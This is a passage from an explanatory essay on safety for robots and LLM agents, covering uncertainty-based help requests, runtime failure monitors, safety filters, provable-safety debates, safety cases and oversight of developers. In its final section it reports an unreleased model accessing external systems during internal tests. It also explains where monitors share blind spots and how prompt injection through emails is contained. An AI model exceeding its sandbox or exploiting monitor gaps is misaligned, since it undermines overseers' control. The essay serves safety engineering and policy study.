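where the brackets mean rounding up. If that value is q, KnowNo keeps all options with a probability of at least 1 − q.

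Suppose there are 99 examples and the target is 85% success. The developers take the 85th value. If it is 0.72, the threshold is 0.28. Somebody now tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter:

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.06 | No |
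| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.03 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.01 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the instruction had mentioned the plastic bowl and the first option had scored 0.93, the robot would have gone ahead.

If new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, the options kept include the right one at least 85% of the time, averaged over possible sets of examples. With 400 examples, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds for a particular set of examples with 99% confidence.

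In tasks with several steps, errors compound and the robot's earlier actions influence the situations it faces later. KnowNo therefore treats each whole task as one example, records the lowest probability that any correct step received, and uses these values to set a threshold that covers all the steps at once.

Ren and colleagues tested this on a real arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. With a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 tasks, compared with 38% when it couldn't ask. But it asked at least one question in 92% of the tasks. The experimenters had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less often.

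A second experiment, in an office kitchen, had a target of 85%. The robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. The theorem also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the planner may not detect the ambiguity, and so the robot may not ask for help. The 85% target is also an average, so a mistake that starts a fire counts the same as one that puts a sweet in the wrong bin.

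### An alarm for a failing policy

A runtime monitor watches a robot while it works and signals likely failure, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. It can catch problems that asking a question before the task wouldn't prevent, such as the gripper dropping a parcel.

The monitor in Gu and colleagues' paper, also called SAFE, is a small neural network that reads a VLA model's internal features at each step. It learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts, each labeled only with its outcome. It outputs a score that rises as failure looks more likely, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that can change during the task.

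Other monitors look for different signs of failure. STAC compares the VLA model's successive plans where they overlap in time, on the theory that a policy in difficulty keeps changing its plan. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 comparison of monitors for single-task policies, found that the best monitors used networks trained only on successful attempts and treated anything unusual as a failure. Gu and colleagues adapted these ideas to VLA models and compared them in simulation. The table shows average AUROC, where guessing would give 50%.

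| What the monitor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE: a small network trained on internal features | 81% | 78% |
| Distance of the features from past successes and failures | 81% | 74% |
| LogpZO, one of the two best methods in FAIL-Detect | 80% | 71% |
| STAC: disagreement between successive plans | 63% | 65% |
| The model's probability for its own output | 56% | 62% |

Some methods don't apply to every VLA model, so the averages cover different experiments. On new tasks, STAC was the best method with one model (85%) but no better than guessing with another (48%). It also has to sample several plans at each step, and sampling ten made the two models about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. SAFE added less than a millisecond.

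The results were much weaker on a real robot arm. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. No method had an AUROC above 64% on tasks it wasn't trained on.

A monitor also needs to warn in time. In simulation, SAFE often raised the alarm early in an attempt, in some cases possibly before the point where a person watching the video judged that the robot had failed. In the published examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. An alarm at that stage may be early enough to call a person for help but too late to keep a dropped glass from breaking.

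SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful attempts. If later successes resemble those attempts, at most a chosen share of them will set off the alarm. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even the limit on false alarms isn't reliable for new tasks, and SAFE exceeded that limit in three of the five sets of experiments.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to make the monitor more reliable by adding recordings with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions, to train it and to set its threshold. In the real-robot test with π0, the monitor's F1 score (the F-measure used in open-set recognition) rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But an alarm that always goes off would have scored 0.73, because most attempts failed. F1 is a poor guide here, since the robot could never finish a task with such an alarm. With a related model, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75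 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the constant alarm. The extra recordings help, but they have to resemble the changes the robot will meet.

### A filter on the final command

A safety filter checks each command just before the motors receive it, and replaces the command if it could lead to a state from which a collision is unavoidable. The filter doesn't need to predict whether the task will succeed.

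In the standard version, engineers choose a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The filter allows a command u only if

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where the left side is the rate at which h would change under u, and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it has to level off. If the condition always holds, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−αt), so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. A function for which some permitted command always exists is called a control barrier function. If the policy proposes a forbidden command, the filter chooses the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

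Suppose the delivery robot moves at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d, and can brake at b metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a suitable function is the distance left over:

h = d − v²/(2b).

Differentiating h shows that the robot's acceleration must be at most b(αh/v − 1). With b = 2, α = 1 and a speed of 2 metres per second, the stopping distance is 1 metre. At 3 metres from the obstacle, the robot may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 2 metres it has to brake at half strength or more, and at 1 metre it has to brake fully. The limit applies whatever the policy proposes, so a VLA model that misinterprets its instruction still can't drive the robot into the obstacle.

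But the proof holds only if the real robot brakes as well as the equations assume. Suppose that on a newly polished floor it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, and a person steps out 1.5 metres ahead and stands still. According to the formula, h is 0.5 and the state is safe. In reality the robot needs 2 metres to stop, and it hits the person at 1 metre per second. An engineer could put b = 1 into the formula, but a robot that can see only 1.5 metres ahead would then have to stay below 1.7 metres per second instead of 2.4. The engineer would also have to know that no floor is more slippery than this one.

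The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still, that the robot knows where the obstacle is, and that someone has already decided what counts as an obstacle. Kim and colleagues note that such filters need a predefined set of unsafe states and an accurate model of how the robot moves, and that robots in unstructured places often have neither. A filter also won't stop a robot from dangerously handing someone a knife blade-first if the movement breaks none of the filter's physical limits.

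### The case for separate guardrails

Kim and colleagues conclude that robots need several safety mechanisms, and that these should be separate from the foundation model. They distinguish three requirements:

- Action safety: the robot keeps within physical limits, such as its distance from people and the force of its grip.
- Decision safety: the action makes sense in context. A soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove, even if the arm can put it there without a collision.
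- Human-centred safety: people can predict and understand the robot's behaviour, and it fits what they want.

Their design has two layers. A monitoring layer checks the outputs of perception, planning and control, and estimates the risk of each. An intervention layer, which no plan or command may bypass, then acts on these estimates at two gates. The decision gate can reject a plan and request a new one, or prompt the user to clarify what they meant. The action gate can change or block each command on its way to the motors, for instance with a safety filter.

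In one example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would cancel the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its gripper. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer responds to the hazard by giving the action gate a larger keep-out zone. Its radius is 1 metre, although 0.3 metres would be enough to avoid a collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain that 1-metre distance. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

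Many developers would rather train safety into the model itself, for example by rewarding responses that people prefer or by training the model to follow written principles. Such a model understands context better than a filter does and can avoid a dangerous plan from the start. Kim and colleagues accept that this training improves typical behaviour, but object that nothing then stops a wrong decision from reaching the motors, and that the model can still go wrong when it meets a hazard unlike those in its training. Data on catastrophic failures are scarce, so the model has little to learn from in the cases that matter most.

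Other engineers rely on a single external safeguard, such as a collision-avoidance filter. That can be enough for a robot that does one job behind a fence, but it does not cover most of decision safety when the robot takes instructions in ordinary language.

More safeguards also mean more interruptions. If two gates each block 5% of good actions and a monitor raises a false alarm on 10%, independently of each other, the robot needlessly stops on about 19% of good actions. Kim and colleagues want the gates to coordinate for this reason. A safeguard can also cause harm, as it did when the Cruise taxi pulled over. An action gate that treated a stationary car in traffic as the main danger would have approved that manoeuvre.

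The paper argues from examples and reports no experiments. It makes a good case that each existing approach leaves gaps, and that something other than the model should have final control over physical limits. The examples can't establish its stronger claim, that modular guardrails are necessary, because that would also require showing that no other design could close those gaps.

### Do the modules share blind spots?

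Two safeguards are much better than one only if they fail in different situations. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in 1% of situations and a monitor misses 10% of these. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the danger, the robot carries out a dangerous action in 0.1% of situations. But suppose half of the dangerous actions come from something that neither the policy nor the monitor can perceive, such as a glass door. The monitor then misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so the rate rises to 0.55%. A second monitor with the same blind spot would reduce the rate only to about 0.51%.

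The mechanisms above could easily overlap in this way, because a planner like KnowNo and a safety filter may both get their scene information from one object detector. If a patch hides a person from that detector, nothing prompts the planner to ask for help, and the filter calculates that the path is clear.

SAFE depends even more directly on the model it monitors, because it reads that model's features. It could miss anything those features leave out, as the CoinRun agents' internal state apparently left out the coin. A consistency check like STAC may miss a different kind of failure, because a VLA model that has memorised where a bottle usually stands may move towards the empty spot as steadily as it would towards the bottle.

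Kim and colleagues therefore want guardrails that share no parameters or training objectives with the model, and as little training data as possible. Their monitors would check explicit outputs such as plans, positions and commands, using extra sensors where possible. SAFE is not an independent safeguard by that standard, though it was the best monitor on average in its own paper's tests. A developer could reasonably use it to catch everyday failures and still install a separate distance sensor that can stop the robot when the camera misses something.

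Kim and colleagues admit that independence is hard to achieve when the guardrail is itself a foundation model, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data. They call for ways to measure how much failure risk two models share. The most serious failures may be too rare for such measurements. If a monitor caught all ten of a robot's serious failures, it could still miss up to 26% of such failures, at 95% confidence.

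## Can safety in an open world be proved, and what can stand in for proof?

Aircraft and nuclear power plants must meet strict safety standards before they may operate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that powerful AI systems should have to do the same, and that tests alone can't show whether they do. Testers spent several months on ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

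They call their alternative guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen in the world as a result of each thing the system might do.
- A safety specification states which of those results are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of a violation.

### What the proof would establish

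The proof would have this form:

*If the world behaves like one of the models in the set M, the chance that the system violates the specification within n steps is at most ε.*

If δ is the chance that the world behaves like none of the models in M, the total risk is at most ε + δ. The verifier provides ε, but δ must be estimated another way.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how δ grows. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − q)^n. If q is one in 10,000, this lower bound falls to about 37% over 10,000 steps. Splitting the run into shorter ones doesn't help unless somebody checks and corrects the model between them.

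The model can be inexact, as long as it allows for everything a pedestrian might do and the verifier requires the specification to hold in each case. Suppose the delivery robot moves at 2 metres per second and takes one second and one metre to stop. If people may run towards it at up to 3 metres per second, it has to start braking 4 metres away from anyone to be sure of stopping before they meet. If the model also allows for cyclists at 8 metres per second, that distance rises to 9 metres, and the robot would hardly move on a busy pavement.

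Some properties can be proved without a model of the world. "The agent never sends a payment above €50" concerns only the system's outputs, so a proof of it holds in any environment. "The agent never causes a customer to lose money" also depends on what happens after the output, so proving it requires a model of customers, banks and thieves.

### Dietterich's objection

The best-known objection came in a discussion about cars. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim tried to show that proofs can be useful in the physical world. A neural network would drive, and a safety filter with proven properties would block any command that broke a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Ordinary engineering tests would measure how often the sensors fail.

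Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist who has long worked on open worlds, replied in the comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. He wrote that this approach handles known hazards well, but that a car also has to estimate its uncertainty about what it sees. He considers that problem solved for variation among familiar scenes. For unfamiliar objects, the car needs an internal representation that separates them from familiar ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee this separation. The car also has to predict how people will move, even as companies keep selling new kinds of vehicles for them to ride. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because the proof would require a perfect measure of the system's ignorance.

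Dietterich's objection is about δ. The theorem by Fang and colleagues supports him, since it rules out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input. But some tasks don't require a "perfect" detector. A car that keeps its distance from anything solid has to detect that a new type of scooter is there, but it doesn't have to recognise the scooter as new.

Manheim agreed with the general claim but denied that it affects the narrower goal of a car that doesn't cause accidents. He compared such a car to software that is provably free of known technical flaws, which is worth having even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password.

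Another commenter questioned whether the driving rules achieve even the narrower goal. Manheim had written that cars following them would have accidents only if their sensors failed. The commenter pointed to slippery roads, misread road layouts and pedestrians who don't follow the rules. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, illegal acts and meteors. The rules require a car to be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian, after allowing for its reaction time. But the revised claim is as much about blame as safety, since a car can still hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van without being at fault.

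Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and renamed his post. By then the two agreed about the logic but still disagreed about how much a proof with assumptions is worth.

### Proving less about a contained system

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, later addressed Dietterich's sentence as a criticism of guaranteed safe AI in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann answers that a specification needn't capture everything people mean by safety and can just define which states the system must not enter.

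It may be enough to prove something weaker still. In the design she describes, an advanced controller runs the system while a simple, cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to show that over the next couple of steps the system will stay where the cautious controller could still rescue it, so it doesn't need to prove that the advanced controller is safe in the long run. If it can't show that a rescue will remain possible, the cautious controller takes over. The cautious controller also takes over when a runtime monitor detects that what happens differs from what the model predicted.

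This works well for errors that first appear without doing serious harm. A robot whose brakes work less well than predicted on a polished floor may detect the problem at its first slow stop and can then drive more carefully. But engineers have to use the model to calculate which states the cautious controller can recover from. If the model wrongly predicts that ice will hold the robot, the error may not show up until the robot falls through.

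Some critics say the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself show that good models are possible. That may be true of the most extreme scenarios, but it doesn't follow that people could write such a model down and audit it. An agent can also do harm, such as deleting a database, without a good model of the world. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit.

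Critics doubt the assumptions can be good enough where it matters. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules for deriving strong guarantees. One of his examples, which Ammann quotes, is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had guarantees that the software would run as designed, but none that the lander would reach the ground safely.

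DNA synthesis machines are a useful test case because the two sides have argued about them in detail. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that building a machine able to prove which sequences are harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in the comments on Ammann's post that nobody had to solve that problem. A biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine refuses all others. The proof would need no biology because it would only cover the machine's outputs. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and a researcher with a harmless new sequence would have to wait for approval.

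Ammann accepts limits of this kind. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open. Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, finds this frustrating because he thinks advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. For instance, Tegmark proposes in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

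A guarantee with conditions is much more useful if something checks those conditions, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he also says that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But his complaint about scope seems fair. The proofs are most convincing for systems with few ways to act on the world, and a general-purpose assistant is valuable because it can act in many ways.

### A standard that expects surprises

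Carmakers have to act before this argument is settled, and their standards don't require proof. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. For example, an emergency braking system might work as designed and still stop the car on a motorway because of a picture of a person on the back of a bus. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

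It sorts scenarios by two questions: do the engineers know about the scenario, and is it hazardous? For the delivery robot, the four groups might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A parked bicycle | A glass door that the camera can't see |
| Unknown | A new style of pushchair, which the robot avoids anyway | A new scooter that moves faster than the robot expects |

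Engineers deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the design or restricting where the machine may operate, and then test whether this worked. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, they use long test drives, randomised simulations and, after release, reports from the field. Each scenario they find moves into the known hazardous group, and then into the known harmless group once it is successfully fixed. Before release, the standard requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't require proof that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain, which nobody could show.

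Field data can give a rough idea of how much is still unknown. Suppose the robots have made a million trips and met 40 kinds of hazard exactly once each. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance of meeting an unrecorded kind of hazard on the next trip at about 40 in a million. At 1,000 trips a day, the robots would meet a new kind roughly every 25 days. If they had met only four kinds exactly once, they would meet a new kind roughly every 250 days.

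The formula applies only if future trips are drawn from the same distribution as past ones, so it doesn't account for a scooter that comes on the market next spring. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar problem with test drives. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and a million safe miles from before that change would then be weak evidence that the next million will be safe.

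### A safety case with its assumptions on display

The argument that the remaining risk is acceptable is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but debate about how to write them for frontier AI has just begun.

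In an open world, a safety case should list its assumptions, include a monitor for each one that can be monitored, and state in advance what happens when an assumption fails. If a monitor goes off, the system may still be safe, but the company no longer has an argument that it is.

LLM agents need this sort of case because nobody can list all their possible failures at design time, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues. The paper cites a benchmark on which none of sixteen popular agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents did much better at avoiding unsafe text (68.4%) than at avoiding unsafe actions (30.4%).

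Suppose the delivery company's agent reads customers' emails, tracks parcels, corrects addresses and pays refunds. It handles 1,000 deliveries a day. The company wants to use it for the next 30 days and makes two claims:

- Wrongful refunds will cost at most €3,000 in total.
- The agent will send at most one parcel in 1,000 to the wrong address.

The first claim holds because the payment system, an ordinary program outside the language model, stops the agent's refunds once they reach €100 in a day, which limits them to 30 × €100 = €3,000 over 30 days. This is true regardless of how customers write or what happens to the tracking tool, and even if an attacker controls the agent completely. The argument assumes that the payment system works and that the agent has no other way to give money away. If somebody adds a tool for issuing vouchers, the argument fails, even if every refund is still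 correct.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running such agents, openly makes the same kind of assumption. It treats the surrounding application and the part that enforces the rules as trusted, and aims only to reduce the model's authority, make risky actions explicit and record what happened.

The company can also stop the agent from issuing refunds when the risk is greatest. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines a monitor that can do this. The monitor has an internal state and two functions. One allows or denies each tool request, and the other updates the state after events such as reading untrusted text. When the agent opens a customer's email, the state changes from "clean" to "exposed", and the monitor denies any refund the agent then requests, so an employee has to pay it instead.

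The second claim rests on a test in which the agent handled 3,000 deliveries without an error, so by the rule of three its error rate is at most about 0.1% while requests and tools resemble those in the test. The company therefore watches the following assumptions:

| Assumption | Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can give money away only through the capped refund tool | Every hour, a program compares the agent's permissions with an approved list | The program removes any others |
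| The tracking tool works as it did in the test | Every ten minutes, a program looks up a parcel whose location is known | Employees do the tracking until the company has repeated the test |
| Requests still resemble those in the test | Employees check 100 deliveries a day | After three errors in a week, the agent may no longer change addresses |
| Somebody responds to alarms | A timer starts with each alarm | After an hour without a response, the agent can only read |

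The approval expires after 30 days, and the agent stops unless the company has verified it again. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest time limits of this kind. The company also has to keep enough employees to take over from the agent, or it will be reluctant to apply its own rules.

The last row of the table reflects another comment by Dietterich, who recommends *Engineering a Safer World* by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The book treats safety as something an organisation has to maintain. Dietterich writes that the biggest threat to safety is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover among the people who maintain it. These losses can leave nobody to read a monitor's alarms.

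### Learning from harm, and from what almost happened

The third row shows how slowly field data can reveal a problem. If the error rate is still 0.1%, a weekly check of 700 deliveries will find three or more errors about 3% of the time, or roughly two false alarms a year. If the rate rises to 1%, the check has a 97% chance of catching it within a week, but by the end of that week about 70 parcels will have gone to the wrong address. A company might accept that if the parcels held shoes, but it couldn't if they held insulin.

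Near misses provide evidence about risks without the harm of an actual failure, and *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) includes detecting them among its methods for safety-critical applications. For an agent, a denied request is a near miss. If the monitor usually denies two refunds a day and one morning denies forty, the company learns that something may be wrong without losing money on those refunds. But the monitor denies only requests that break an existing rule. Because no rule covers the voucher tool, the agent could issue free vouchers without producing any near misses.

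More sophisticated monitors have the same limit, because somebody still has to define the unsafe states or write the rules. *ProbGuard* (2025) models an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain and estimates the chance that it will reach an unsafe state, so that it can step in before the agent gets there. The calculation takes less than 50 milliseconds for household robots and about 100 for self-driving cars. The AGENT-C system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) restricts what the model can generate to enforce rules about the order of actions, such as "check the customer's identity before paying a refund". In its tests, agents followed the rules 100% of the time and did no harm.

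A general alarm for anything unusual doesn't remove this limit, because detectors often miss unfamiliar inputs. A cap on refunds works better because it restricts the loss regardless of the cause. Its designers still had to recognize that refunds could lose money, but they didn't have to foresee the email, faulty tool or fraud that would cause the loss.

### Who checks the developers?

AI developers have adopted parts of this approach for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks under Californian and EU law. It covers the models OpenAI releases and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, because these might get around human oversight. A model used internally can do damage before anyone has approved its release.

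That happened, or nearly did, the same summer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. The company tightened its sandboxes (the closed environments where it runs models), network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. So a developer will sometimes restrict its own work when an assumption fails, even if that delays a major project. But OpenAI added these restrictions only after its assumption that the tests were contained had failed, and it decided for itself how long to pause.

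Outside checks have been slower to develop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies from AI companies. In the three it compared on this point, the developers said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which doesn't give an outsider the power to refuse a release.

Without that power, a company can write a safety case to fit a decision it has already made. Suppose the delivery company has promised investors that its agent will launch on Monday, and the audit finds a third error on Friday. Someone at the company might argue that one error shouldn't count because the customer's handwriting was ambiguous, and that the limit should have been five errors anyway. Each change may be defensible on its own. Such changes are harder to make if the company has to give its limits and assumptions to an independent reviewer before the results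 come in, and needs the reviewer's consent to alter them.

OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules that August, after concluding that they were out of date. In an open world, a company should revise its rules after a surprise, but a company that found its old rules inconvenient would revise them too. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart unless they see both versions and the reasons for each change.

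Some developers now want the government to take on part of this job. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and will support state laws until Congress acts. If the requirements were law, a company seeking approval at least couldn't waive them by itself. The regulator would still need staff who can find omissions in a company's safety argument, such as the missing voucher tool.
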